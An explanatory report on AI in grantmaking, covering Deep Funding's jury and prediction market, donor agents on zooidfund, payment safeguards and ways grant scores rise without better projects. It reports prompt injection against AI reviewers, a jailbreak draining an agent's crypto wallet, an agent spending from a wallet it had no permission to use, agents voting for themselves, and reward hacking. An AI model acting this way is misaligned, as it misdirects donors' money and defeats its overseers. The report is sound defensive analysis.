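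Extreme answers are a separate problem. One juror rated Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. When Niemerg reconciled this with all the other comparisons, Solidity ended up with about a quarter of the money. Solidity would surely have done well anyway, so it is unclear how much of that quarter was due to one juror. But the juror could not see what effect the answer would have. An interface could show jurors, before they confirm, that a multiple of 999 leaves the other project with 0.1% of the two projects' combined share.

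Deep Funding's organisers have considered asking jurors only which project is better, not how many times better. Answers would be quicker and less erratic, but a narrow win would count as much as an overwhelming one. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, a status report on the next round, explains that the organisers kept asking for multiples partly to avoid spreading the money too evenly. Even shares would also reward developers for splitting one project into several.

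### The 2025–26 round

The next round, part of Gitcoin's GG24 grants programme, has $350,000 to divide among 98 core projects and their dependencies. AI played a large part in selecting the core projects. The organisers carried over 44 from the trial and gathered 201 more through an open call and experts' suggestions. They used the trial's winning model to pick the top 80 of the new projects, and people then removed inactive projects and consumer apps, which left 53. The organisers added Deep Funding's own code by hand as the last project, hoping the scheme could help fund itself.

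Niemerg built Verdict, a new website for the jury, and opened it to the public in December 2025. A juror picks the three projects she considers most valuable, receives seven more at random, and compares them in pairs. Beside each pair she sees AI-written summaries and an AI's suggested answer, with a multiple and a short explanation. She can skip pairs she doesn't feel qualified to judge.

Jurors liked the summaries best, and some judged projects they would otherwise have skipped. Buterin shared the announcement, but only about 50 people logged in over some three months, and roughly 20 finished. Most of the useful data came from people whom Devansh Mehta, who leads the programme, had contacted personally. Almost all the judgements on dependencies came from sessions he held with a project's maintainers, in person or on a call.

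Niemerg concludes that the main obstacle is motivation, and proposes funding a project only if someone connected with it completes the comparisons. This would bring in people who know the software well. But every juror would also be competing for the money she is dividing, so the organisers would at least have to keep jurors from judging their own projects.

The status report counts about 200 comparisons between core projects. Each comparison involves two of the 98 projects, so a typical project appeared in only about four, and one odd answer could change its share considerably. A committee of three, including Mehta, reads the judgements and accepts only those with strong reasons. This should remove careless answers, but it also gives three people much influence over what counts as the jury's view. The status report says that the committee "holds significant power" and invites suggestions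 for its design. Publishing the rejected judgements would let outsiders check whether the committee favours certain projects.

### Betting on the jury

In this round a prediction market divides the money, and the contest between models only helps to recruit and test traders. Each project has a token that eventually pays out the project's share of $1, as determined by the jury's comparisons. Anyone can buy a full set of tokens for $1, because the shares add up to 1. If a token costs 3 cents, a trader who expects the jury to give the project 5% buys it, which pushes up the price. The final prices determine each project's share of the money.

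Yeung and colleagues give several reasons for the change. In a contest, one person can enter many models and hope that one does well by luck, whereas a trader who backs many guesses loses money on the bad ones. Traders can also specialise in the projects they know, and a market can run continuously instead of ending with a single winner. At lower levels of the graph, traders don't know which links the jury will examine, so they have a reason to price all of them carefully.

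They also hope that the market will be more accurate than the jury. A trader who doesn't know who the jurors are can't predict their personal quirks, so her best guess of their verdict is what the project is really worth. This works for quirks that vary from juror to juror, but if most jurors share a bias, such as favouring famous projects, traders can predict it and make money by betting on it.

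The market also needs enough money in it to make bad trades expensive. The organisers argue that a project which buys its own token to inflate its share will lose money to better-informed traders. However, a project gains $3,500 from the pool by raising its share one percentage point, and traders had placed only about $1,500 in trades when the status report appeared. The cost of raising the share depends on how much money the organisers have supplied for others to trade against, but the project could well profit, especially if it buys just before the market closes, when nobody has time to respond. Gitcoin's rules let the evaluators' judgement replace the market's price when manipulation seems likely.

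With so little trading, the starting prices matter a lot. They came from the model that won the trial. Foundry, a toolkit for developers, led with 3.3%, or about $11,600, followed by go-ethereum with 3.1%. An equal split would give each project about $3,600. If few traders correct these prices, an AI model will have set most of the allocation before the jury has any effect on it.

Gitcoin planned to settle the final shares only after its next round, GG25. The contest over core projects closed on 19 June 2026, and a later page of *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* shows an entrant still waiting for the final ranking. No list of final payments appears to be public, so it isn't yet clear who gained from the scheme or whether the money did any good.

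### Whether the jury is independent of the AI

A jury can only check an AI if the jurors' judgements don't come from the AI. People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen (anchoring). Verdict shows jurors a number with every pair.

Niemerg first tried generating the suggestions by having an LLM imitate the ten most active jurors. The imitations tended to pick whichever project came first and to answer "5 times" regardless of the projects. He then based the suggestions on weights that Gasquez had produced, and told the LLM to depart from them less than 10% of the time. Gasquez's modelling has therefore affected which projects could take part, the market's starting prices and the advice jurors see. A mistake in it could pass through all three stages, and the jury's agreement with the results would then seem to confirm them.

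The link is even closer for dependencies. An AI searches each project's code to see how the project uses each component, then compares components in pairs and fits weights to the results. These weights serve as the market's starting prices. They also fill in the table that Verdict shows to the project's maintainers, who typically correct four to seven entries.

Anas, an entrant in the dependency contest, treated the pre-filled weights as his best guide because "most jurors probably edit only a few values". Another entrant's model got 60% of its predictive power from the AI's ranking of a project's components.

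This doesn't prove that the jurors were anchored, since the AI may have been right. Several maintainers said it had found their three to five most important components in nearly every case. They also overruled it at times, for instance to give more weight to a component that mattered for upcoming work the AI didn't know about. The trial's attempt to have maintainers compare dependencies in pairs had also shown that they were unlikely to judge 70 components from scratch.

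The organisers could test whether the suggestions influence jurors by hiding them from a random half. If those jurors agreed with the AI much less often than the others, the suggestions would be influencing the verdict. A funder who wants to keep the suggestions could show them only after each juror has recorded a first answer, and grade the AI against the first answers alone. The factual summaries are less likely to sway jurors, but Niemerg's LLM knew each project's rank when it wrote them, so jurors may be able to infer the expected answer even from these.

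### Tuning to known answers

In the dependency contest, entrants had to set 3,677 weights to divide the credit for each of 83 projects among its components. About a week before the planned close, the organisers published the jury's answers for 162 of these weights, all from three projects.

Anas used these 162 answers to decide how to combine eight public signals, and cut his error from 1.037 to 0.910. The error is the sum of the differences between his weights and the jury's. Each project's weights add up to 1, so an error of 1.037 across three projects means that about 17% of the money would go to the wrong components. Tuning reduced this to 15%. The improvement is small, and he measured it on the same answers he had used for tuning, so it is weak evidence of how well his weights would match the jury's on the other 80 projects.

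Bobs ran a stricter test by training one of his models on two projects and having it predict the third. It misplaced between 58% and 77% of the third project's money, compared with between 4% and 9% of each project's money when it trained on all three. Copying the AI's pre-filled weights would have misplaced far less. The three juries had divided credit quite differently, so a rule that fits one project can fail badly on another. One jury gave 59% to a single component, while another gave 20% to each of three.

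Other entrants used the answers directly. One, who signs as Ash, had an LLM act as a juror and reduced his score from 0.36 to 0.075 (lower is better). But in his prompt for one project, he told the LLM that three components were worth about 0.20 each, which was exactly what the jury had decided. In the contest over core projects, the organisers published the weights of 50 of the 98 projects in June 2026. One entrant copied them and gave the other 48 projects almost nothing. His error fell from 0.2555 to practically zero and he reached first place, although his allocation would have left nearly half the projects without a grant.

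Entrants can also tune a model to answers they never see. A team called Omniacs.DAO had ChatGPT and Grok make small changes to its entry and keep those that improved its place on the public leaderboard. This is a form of reward hacking, and it temporarily put the team first in one of the three contests and third in another.

The usual defence is to keep some judgements secret and use only those for the final ranking, as Deep Funding plans to. But the secret set must be large enough to distinguish good models from lucky ones, and a jury of about 20 gives too few answers to set many aside. A funder could instead recruit a new jury after entries close. The funder could also limit how often entrants see their scores, and reject any model that does no better than a simple baseline such as equal shares.

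### Causes without a dependency graph

The comparisons don't need a dependency graph, and the graph turned out to be a poor guide to what jurors value. Anas measured how central each core project was in the graph and found almost no relationship with the jury's weights (a rank correlation of −0.13). Jurors gave high weights to technical specifications and to the programs that run the network, but little other software depends on these. A formula based on the graph would have distributed the money differently, which is a good reason to ask a jury.

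Our lead-poisoning foundation could ask its trustees to compare projects in the same way, and with 20 finalists it might not need an AI to extend their judgements. Five trustees could split the 190 possible pairs between them and, at three minutes per pair, finish in about two hours each, once they had read the applications. Gasquez asks why Deep Funding doesn't pay projects directly based on the jury's comparisons, without the market. For a small set of projects, this seems the better method. All 240 applications would form far too many pairs for the trustees to compare, and an AI that learned from a few hundred judgements could save a lot of work.

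However, the foundation should ask its jurors a different question. Hardhat, a tool for Ethereum developers, relies on Microsoft's programming language TypeScript, but the jury gave TypeScript no share of Hardhat's credit. Bobs attributes this to Microsoft not needing the grant. If he is right, the jurors were considering what difference the money would make, although Deep Funding had asked them about value. A foundation that cares about counterfactual impact could ask which project would do more good with the next $100,000.

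*GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* describes a Gitcoin contest, run without a graph, in which 11 models predicted how $1.5 million in grants would be divided before the round took place. Entrants had 36 hours. The best model had an error of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for random guesses, but random guessing is a weak baseline and the previous year's shares would have been a fairer one. The models relied on signs such as how many donors a project had previously attracted. They were predicting how much money projects would raise, so a funder who followed them would mostly repeat the preferences of past donors.

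The retrospective suggests using such predictions to spot suspicious results or to estimate what a project would have received in a round it missed. One weakness it mentions is that organisers with several lists to choose from may pick the one that favours their friends. One reader replied that he had seen no demand for simulated rounds, and many funders don't publish the grant amounts that such contests require. Buterin was more positive and called the challenge worth refining, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win*.

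A cause without a graph loses the ability to pass money down to the people whose work made a success possible. Software projects list what they depend on, but an AI still had to discard more than half of some 13,000 listed links as irrelevant. No such list exists for a ban on lead paint. The ban may have depended on a laboratory that tested the paint, a doctor who published results from the first blood samples and a journalist who kept reporting on the issue, and each might remember the others' part differently. The foundation could ask its grantees to name the groups they relied on and set aside part of each grant for those groups. But if that part came out of the grantee's own share, the grantee would have a reason to name very few.

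## AI agents that choose recipients and pay them

In Deep Funding, months pass between an AI's proposal and a payment, so people have time to object. An AI agent with its own wallet can find a recipient, decide how much to give and send the money within minutes.

AI agents are quickly gaining the ability to make payments. *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (Bonk, 2026) describes a wallet feature that lets ChatGPT's agents buy things for their users. *First AI agent donation made to a UK charity* (Lake, 2026) reports that the food bank charity Trussell received the UK's first donation made entirely through an AI agent. The payments company GoCardless set up the donation, a monthly Direct Debit, as part of a live testing scheme run by the financial regulator. But an agent can set up a payment without helping to choose who receives it.

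### How an agent gives on zooidfund

On zooidfund, AI agents can choose recipients and pay them. Its founder, Alex Novikau, has worked in humanitarian aid for more than 20 years. Any person, community group or charity can post a campaign. The site removes harmful content but doesn't check whether the claims in campaigns are true. It has no AI of its own and never holds the donations.

The donor supplies the agent and gives it a mandate written in ordinary language and a wallet holding USDC, a digital token worth one US dollar. The operating guide, ClawHub's *zooidfund*, includes a sample mandate under which the agent looks through the active campaigns every Tuesday at 14:00 and gives $50 only if one fits its mission and has enough evidence behind it.

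The agent searches the campaigns, reads their descriptions and sees which other agents have given and why. Campaigns can also include evidence such as medical records, official letters and photos of damaged homes. To open these files, an agent must be registered, have given at least $10 in the past 30 days, and pay one cent per request. An agent told to give only after reading this evidence could therefore never meet the $10 requirement.

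These conditions are meant to stop people from harvesting sensitive documents in bulk, but they seem too weak. A thousand requests cost $10, and a harvester could presumably give the qualifying $10 to their own campaign.

The agent then has to decide how much to trust the campaign. ClawHub's *Credibility Action Gate*, an add-on, has the agent check whether the evidence is strong enough to justify the size of the proposed action. A plausible story with one photo might justify giving $5 but not $500. The donor's mandate still determines which causes matter.

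If the agent decides to give, it requests the recipient's address and sends the USDC using separate wallet software. It then reports the transaction to the site, which checks the sender, recipient and amount and publishes the agent's reasons. Nobody can reverse the payment. The agent can also decline, or propose a gift and wait for the donor to approve it. The guide recommends that donors start by approving gifts themselves and move to scheduled giving once they trust the agent's reasoning.

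### What has happened so far

There are very few results so far. Strangers have posted real campaigns of mixed quality, but both active agents belonged to the founder, who considers the experiment too small to draw conclusions from. He has invited other donors to join with small budgets and share records of what their agents rejected or referred to a person, because the public feed shows only gifts.

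Most of the failures listed in the guide are mechanical. An agent may pay from a wallet other than the one it registered, send the wrong amount, or qualify to see evidence but have wallet software that can't pay the one-cent fee. According to the guide, agents will also eventually give to dishonest campaigns. Without visits to recipients, it will be hard to tell how often this happens.

The best argument for zooidfund is that it makes small gifts worth investigating. Few people would spend an hour checking documents before giving a stranger $5, but an agent can do it for a few cents. Agents could then judge people with no charity behind them on evidence those people supply. This would help when there is little information online about a recipient, which misleads forecasters that rely on the web.

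Novikau worries that AI assessment may instead favour whoever leaves the best digital trail, which he calls "machine-legibility privilege". A recipient on zooidfund needs internet access, a crypto wallet and preferably some paperwork, and many of the poorest people have none of these. AI has also made convincing letters and photos easy to produce, although the guide argues that such paperwork is hard to fake in large quantities. Other agents' gifts are weak evidence too, because a fraudster could have his own agent donate to his campaign and publish glowing reasons, and he would get the money back.

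The founder also presented zooidfund as a contribution to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He hoped that records of agents giving money away could eventually help train future models. A critic replied that this badly oversold a narrow donation platform, because its agents run on models other people trained, and a few records of small gifts are weak evidence of how advanced AI would behave when its constraints fail. The founder called this fair, but maintained that developers neglect charitable uses of agents compared with commercial ones. The criticism seems right, though it doesn't bear on whether zooidfund is a good way to give. Novikau himself has said that the platform has plausible beneficiaries but no clear demand yet.

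### Agents choosing as a group

In April 2025, an experiment called AI Village gave four AI agents a computer each, a shared chat room and the task of raising money for a charity of their choice. They had no budget to give away. According to AI Digest's *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*, the agents chose Helen Keller International after briefly discussing GiveWell's cost-effectiveness figures. One agent cited $3,500 per life saved through vitamin A supplements. They later added the Malaria Consortium for European donors.

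The agents raised $1,481 for the first charity and $503 for the second, or $1,984 in total. They needed a lot of human help. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes an agent that wrote a thank-you email to donors and made up the address, a mistake that a person had to point out. Today's models are far more capable, but how the agents chose charities is still of some interest because they relied on an existing evaluation, as a busy human donor might. Few campaigns on zooidfund will have such an evaluation.

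In early 2026, Circle, the company that issues USDC, held a software contest in which AI agents submitted projects and voted on who would win shares of a $30,000 prize pool. Circle's *Altruist and Adversary* (2026) counts 204 submissions and 1,851 votes, and reports that 27% of the votes went to invalid entries. Each entrant had to vote for five other projects, but many of the leading entrants didn't, and some lost prizes as a result. Some agents voted for themselves or offered to trade votes.

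Circle suspects that people were behind some of this, because at least one model refused when the researchers asked it to write a vote-trading offer. Either way, it would be a problem for a funder. A funder who lets applicants' agents help divide the money should have software reject invalid votes, because instructions alone did not prevent them.

### Treasuries that pay by fixed rules

A funder can also automate payments without giving an AI any discretion. *AI & Autonomous Funding* (Owocki, 2026) describes Revnets, treasuries whose rules nobody can change after launch. They have no owner and no vote, so applicants have nobody to persuade. AutoPGF pays out according to signals chosen in advance, such as how much people use a piece of software, but unlike Revnets, it lets people adjust the settings.

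The lead-poisoning foundation could promise $20 for every child's blood test that an approved laboratory confirms. Clinics would know exactly what they would earn, and the foundation would need no AI to read their applications. But the foundation would also have to pay for testing children in a wealthy suburb, or for testing one child five times. An agent with discretion could refuse to pay for such tests, but a clinic could also persuade it to pay for them.

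Fixed rules therefore suit results that are easy to count and hard to fake. They are a poor fit for zooidfund's campaigns, where the main question is whether a stranger's story is true. A funder can let an agent judge the story and use fixed rules to limit what it can pay.

### Persuading an agent to pay

In September 2025, Buterin warned against using an AI to allocate funding. In a post reproduced in ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto*, he predicted that people would insert "a jailbreak plus 'gimme all the money'" wherever they could. A jailbreak is text that gets an AI to ignore its rules.

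Vitalik Buterin warned against "naive AI governance" in response to a demonstration by Eito Miyamura, a software entrepreneur. The demonstration suggested that hidden commands in a calendar invitation could trick ChatGPT into revealing private data (Richardson, 2025, *Vitalik Buterin Warns Against ‘Naive AI Governance,’ Pushes for This Market-Driven Alternative*). The same trick can work in a grant application. Buterin proposed the approach behind Deep Funding as an alternative.

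An attack of roughly this kind succeeded in May 2026. Zealynx, a security company, reports that somebody talked an AI agent into releasing crypto tokens worth about $150,000 to $180,000 from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. The payment software had no bug and followed the agent's instructions. The wallet didn't belong to a charity, but a charity's agent would be an easier target in one respect, because its job is to read strangers' requests for money and agree to some of them.

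An agent can also misuse money without anyone persuading it. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that needed tokens to test an app. When it couldn't get free ones, it spent tokens from a wallet it had no permission to use. These were test tokens with little real value, but a donor should still assume that her agent may spend any money it can reach, whatever the mandate allows.

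### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is to put little money in the wallet. An automated security review, ClawHub's *zooidfund* (2026), recommends a separate wallet with a low balance and limits on both single gifts and total spending. A limit on single gifts isn't enough, since a fraudster with 20 campaigns could collect $50 through each. A donor who puts $200 in the wallet can lose only $200, even if the agent gives it all to fraudsters, but if the wallet refills automatically every week, she could lose $10,400 in a year.

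A low balance also prevents the agent from responding to an exceptional need. For a single payment, a donor can use a card with a built-in limit. Hodges (2025), in *I Donated to Sherrod Brown via ChatGPT*, had an agent make a $50 political donation with a virtual card that expired after one charge.

The limit has to apply to whatever sends the money. PolicyLayer's *donate*, a page from a company that filters agents' actions, rates zooidfund's "donate" function as low risk because it only returns payment instructions. The rating is technically correct, but a donor who relied on it might leave the wallet that sends the money unprotected.

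Since a USDC payment is final, any delay has to come before it. ClawHub's *Publish Clawtrust* advertises a service for agents that includes daily spending limits, a 60-minute queue and a chance to cancel. An hour is useful if somebody is watching, but not if the agent pays while the donor is asleep. A two-day delay would give the donor time to check, but a family facing eviction the next day would get the money too late. Recurring payments are safer because a donor who discovers a mistake can cancel the remaining instalments.

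A list of approved recipients is stronger protection if the wallet enforces it. An agent that can pay only 30 known charities can't send money to a persuasive stranger. But it also can't pay the overlooked recipients who are the main reason for using something like zooidfund. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent make one small gift to a newcomer and require a person's approval for any further gifts.

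Identity checks make it harder for one person to run 20 campaigns. Zooidfund checks that a payment came from the agent's registered wallet, and some wallet providers compare recipients with sanctions lists, but neither check shows who wrote the campaign. Requiring campaign creators to show a passport would help identify them, but a real person can still invent an emergency. The requirement would also exclude people who lost their papers in a flood or war.

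A donor could have a second AI review each gift. Suppose each of two reviewers approves 10% of fraudulent campaigns and wrongly rejects 10% of honest ones, and a gift needs both approvals. If their errors are independent, together they approve only 1% of fraudulent campaigns but reject 19% of honest ones. If both reviewers run on the same model and read the same text, they will probably make the same mistakes, and the second review adds little. The second reviewer should use a different model and, where possible, check facts with an outside source, such as the hospital named in a letter.

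An agent can escalate doubtful cases to a person, but it will not escalate a false story that it has accepted as true. Software should therefore trigger the referral under fixed conditions, such as a new recipient, a gift above $100 or a sudden change of payment address. Each referral takes a person's time, and ten minutes of that time may cost more than a $5 gift.

Some charities require the donor to approve each donation. The *donation guide for AI agents* (2026) from Transforming Cleft, a Canadian charity that helps children with cleft conditions, lets an agent find a campaign and draft a one-off donation. The donor then chooses the amount and approves the payment in her own wallet. The agent never sees her card details, and a retry after an error uses the same reference number, which prevents a double charge. This suits a donor who already knows which charity she wants to support, but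 one who wants to make hundreds of small gifts to strangers would have to approve each of them.

Finally, the donor needs a switch that stops all payments at once. Owocki mentions circuit breakers, which pause an AI's actions automatically when a safety condition is met. A donor might set one to trip after five gifts in an hour, or when several new campaigns share a payment address. False alarms will delay money for people who need it, and a malicious applicant might set one off to block his rivals. The switch should cut off the agent's access to the wallet, because a message telling the agent to stop works only if the agent obeys. The donor can test the switch with a one-dollar payment before she puts in the rest of the budget.

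## How grant scores can rise without better projects

An AI may well score most applicants' proposals to a foundation, and a score can rise without any improvement in the project. Applicants can hide instructions to the AI in a document, which security researchers call prompt injection. They can also openly rewrite an application to match what the AI scores highly. A funder can also cause the problem by training an allocator on a proxy, such as the results that grantees report, because the allocator may learn to favour whatever raises the reported figures.

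Researchers have found hidden instructions in real scientific manuscripts, and experiments show that automated rewriting raises the scores AI gives. The danger from an allocator trained on a proxy is inferred from Goodhart's law and from how AI systems behave in other settings.

Nearly all the evidence comes from papers submitted to AI conferences, and the rest from research grants. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that few studies test AI on proposals because unsuccessful proposals and reviewers' scores are usually confidential, whereas some conferences publish rejected papers and reviewers' scores. A paper reports finished work, while a charity's application mostly describes plans. The same tricks could therefore work better or worse on an application, so the effect sizes below are only a rough guide to philanthropy.

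### Hidden instructions

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 manuscripts containing hidden requests for AI reviewers to give a favourable verdict. That number is tiny, but it includes only detected cases. ICLR, a leading AI conference, now treats the practice as research misconduct.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a hidden instruction works by having 12 models review 898 conference papers with and without one. Among papers that a model rated below 8 out of 10 without the instruction, the table shows the share that the same model rated 8 or higher with it.

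| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94% | 92% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65% | 69% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8% | 8% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 8% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | under 1% | 5% | under 1% |

The GPT-5 family resisted much better than the Gemini models. Age does not explain the difference, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came out two months after GPT-5.4. The comparison is a little unfair to Gemini, because GPT-5.4 is a strict marker that had rated around nine in ten papers below 8, and many of those started from lower scores. But most of the gap is real, since Gemini 3 Flash raised its score for about 74% of its low-rated papers and GPT-5.4 did so for only 7% to 13%.

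Even GPT-5.4 made fewer criticisms of about a third of the papers when they contained the instruction, though some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. A funder who ignores the scores and reads only the comments could therefore still be misled.

The benchmark tried one simple kind of attack, and a determined applicant could find a better one. In *SafeReview*, Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026) alternated between training one model to write hidden instructions and training another to resist them. The trained attacker's instructions also worked on GPT-5.4, so the low figures in the table do not mean that models are immune. The model trained against an improving attacker held up better than one trained on a fixed set of attacks. A funder would be wise to have somebody test her AI adviser against recent attacks before each grant round.

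### Rewriting to suit the AI

Hiding instructions to the AI adviser in a grant application is dishonest, and a funder who finds them can reject the application. Applicants may usually use AI to improve their writing, which can also raise scores.

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had an AI review 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. They then gave each paper and its review to an LLM, told it to rewrite the paper to score higher, and had the AI reviewer score the new version. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents, and nobody ran a new experiment or checked the new text.

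Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and reviewing model, the average score rose by 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly all of them. Both rewriting models came from OpenAI. Scores from Anthropic's Claude rose too, but those from OpenAI's reviewing models tended to rise more.

Much of the change was in style. On average, a rewrite added about 52 hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and removed 29. It added about 34 emphatic words, such as "strong" and "robust", and removed 23. The researchers also read five papers whose scores had gone up by at least a point. One had gained a section of accuracy figures for an experiment that never took place, and another had gained a theorem without a proof. The equivalent in a charity's application would be an invented pilot study. An applicant who doesn't read the rewrite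 carefully could submit such a claim without knowing it.

Part of the 0.45-point gain may be deserved. Clear writing helps a reader judge a project, and one rewrite added a discussion of a method's dangers that the researchers thought sensible. They did not have experts compare the original and rewritten versions blind, so we can't tell how much of the gain a careful person would also have given.

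Similar tools already exist for grants. *FundingClaw* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes research proposals and revises each draft until its own AI reviewer gives it 8 out of 10 or it runs out of rounds. *Assisting Research Proposal Writing with Large Language Models* (2025) also describes feeding an AI's grades back to the model that writes the text. The higher scores may reflect real improvements in the proposals. FundingClaw also searches the literature and verifies the applicant's publications, and experienced applicants and reviewers scored its proposals much as the AI judge did. But a system that revises until the score is high enough will exploit errors in the reviewer's scoring as readily as it corrects errors in the proposal.

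AI reviewers also seem to miss many of the flaws that make a proposal worse. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, inserted 42 kinds of flaw into six real applications to a UK research council or into the descriptions of the funding calls. For example, they inflated budgets or removed key staff. The AI reviewers missed nearly 80% of the flaws. The best method, which reviewed an application section by section, caught about 29%. All the methods missed most changes that made the writing less clear, probably because LLMs are good at guessing what an author meant.

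The reviewing model was fairly small. No human reviewers looked for the same flaws, so people might have missed many of them too. But if stronger models have the same weakness, an applicant gains by polishing the proposal and loses little by leaving out an awkward detail about costs.

*When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) connects this to Goodhart's law. A coherent work plan used to be evidence of serious preparation because it took effort to write. Now that an AI can produce one in minutes, it is much weaker evidence, but reviewers still reward it. The article also notes that AI reduces the disadvantage of applicants who struggle with the language. A ban on AI writing would therefore be a poor solution, even if a funder could enforce it.

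### Two applicants and one rewrite

Suppose two charities apply to the lead-poisoning foundation, which has room for one more grant. Its AI adviser scores the stronger project at 6.2 and the weaker one at 5.9. Rewriting an application adds 0.45 points, so if only the weaker project's application were rewritten, it would score 6.35 and rank first.

| Who rewrites | Weaker project | Stronger project | Winner |
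|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.90 | 6.20 | Stronger |
| Only the weaker | 6.35 | 6.20 | Weaker |
| Both | 6.35 | 6.65 | Stronger |

If only the weaker charity rewrites its application, it takes the grant from a better project, and the rewrite costs it 25 cents. If both rewrite, the original ranking returns and neither gains an advantage. But whatever the other does, each charity is better off rewriting, so before long they all will.

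Even when both charities rewrite their applications, the foundation's decisions can change. With a fixed pass mark of 6.3, neither project would have passed before, but both do now. A third charity that doesn't know about rewriting tools, or considers them dishonest, falls behind both. The original order returns only if everyone gains about the same amount, and in the experiment some scores fell after a rewrite. If the weaker project gained 0.8 points and the stronger one 0.3, the weaker would win by 6.7 to 6.5.

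A 0.45-point advantage can matter a great deal in a crowded field. If the foundation's 240 scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, a rewrite would move an applicant from the middle of the list past about 42 others.

### How AI reviews differ from human ones

Tailoring a proposal to an AI reviewer would be harder if AI reviewers differed in what they rated highly. Baumann and colleagues examined all 75,800 reviews of papers under consideration at ICLR 2026. Detection software had classed 21% of the reviews as entirely AI-written. The researchers converted each review into a list of numbers representing its content and wording, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. AI reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, slightly more than the 0.467 for the other reviews.

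The difference in similarity was larger when the researchers generated the AI reviews themselves. Two AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for two human reviews. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22% of the papers, while no phrase of that length appeared in even 1% of the real reviews. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because it used only two models and gave both the same instructions. Reviews can also use similar language and still make different points.

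If AI reviewers keep raising the same few concerns, applicants can learn them and address each one in advance, whether or not it matters for their project.

The researchers then tested how well the two kinds of score predicted which papers ICLR accepted. They measured this with AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For example, if two accepted papers scored 7 and 5 and three rejected papers scored 6, 4 and 3, the accepted paper would have the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC would be 5/6, or about 0.83.

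For 8,015 papers with at least one human review and one AI review, the average human score had an AUC of 0.82 and the average AI score had an AUC of 0.71. In 100 random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper would have the higher average human score about 82 times and the higher average AI score about 71 times.

This is weaker evidence against AI reviewers than it looks. An average of several scores is less noisy than a single score, and when the researchers kept only papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap shrank to 0.80 against 0.75. The decision-makers had also read these reviews and may have given more weight to those that seemed human. The AUC measures how well scores agreed with the conference's decisions, which may themselves have been wrong about which papers were good. All the reviews together reached 0.88, which suggests that the AI reviews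 contained some information the human ones lacked, or at least that the decision-makers took them into account.

### Proposals that resemble past winners

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) offer the best evidence from real grants in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, which linked LLM use to less original US federal proposals. They used the frequency of certain words to estimate how much of each abstract an LLM had written or altered. They measured distinctiveness as the average distance in content between an abstract and everything the same agency had funded the year before. Because they compared each researcher's proposals with that researcher's other proposals, the results don't simply show that weaker or stronger researchers use LLMs more.

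The table shows the changes associated with a move from fairly low LLM use (the 25th percentile) to fairly high use (the 75th). The agencies are the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research.

| | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of funded projects | 5 percentile points lower | 4 percentile points lower |
| Chance of funding | No clear link | About 4 percentage points higher |
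| Publications in the first year or two | No clear link | About 5% more |
| Highly cited publications | No clear link | No clear link |

The NIH results could be a case of proposals winning more money without leading to better research. Alternatively, researchers may use LLMs more for safe, well-defined projects, which could be easier both to fund and to publish. Or LLM-assisted proposals may be clearer, and so deserve their success. The study's data cannot show which explanation is right. Its data on unsuccessful proposals come from only two universities, and important papers may take longer than two years to appear and attract citations.

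The loss of distinctiveness seems to involve ideas as well as style. When the researchers had an LLM rewrite abstracts from 2021, before such tools were common, the measure of distinctiveness barely changed. But Baumann and colleagues used different software and found that rewriting alone made the openings of papers 6.5% more alike. Both results could be right if LLMs make researchers' language more uniform and also steer them towards familiar projects.

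If the lead-poisoning foundation mostly funded blood tests last year, an LLM that helps applicants will probably suggest blood tests this year, and an adviser trained on last year's winners will score those proposals highly. Scores would rise, and the foundation might never hear about a cheaper way to keep lead out of spices.

### Training an allocator on reported results

A foundation that no longer wants to judge applications by their prose might train its allocator on results. If it used the number of children each past grantee reported testing, the allocator would learn to favour applications that resemble those of the grantees with the highest counts. Like a fixed payment per test, this would reward grantees for testing in richer districts with little lead, or for counting a repeat test as a new child.

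Suppose each reported result is the true result plus some exaggeration, and the two are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, exaggeration accounts for half of the lead that grantees with the best reported results have over the rest. Once grantees realise that their reports determine future grants, some will exaggerate more. If the spread of exaggeration doubles, exaggeration accounts for four-fifths of the lead. The allocator could still predict reported results very well throughout, so the foundation would see no sign of trouble.

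Research funders could have the same problem with publications. An allocator trained on NIH grants to predict how many papers a project will produce might favour proposals with signs of LLM use, since these are associated with about 5% more papers. A funder who wanted important discoveries would have no evidence that she was getting more of them.

An AI allocator that raises grant scores without funding better projects is reward hacking, which doesn't require bad intentions. The closest observed parallel is probably a rewriting model that invented results after researchers told it to raise a score. Entrants in Deep Funding's contests did something similar by hand when they tuned their models to known jurors' answers.

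### What the defences can and cannot do

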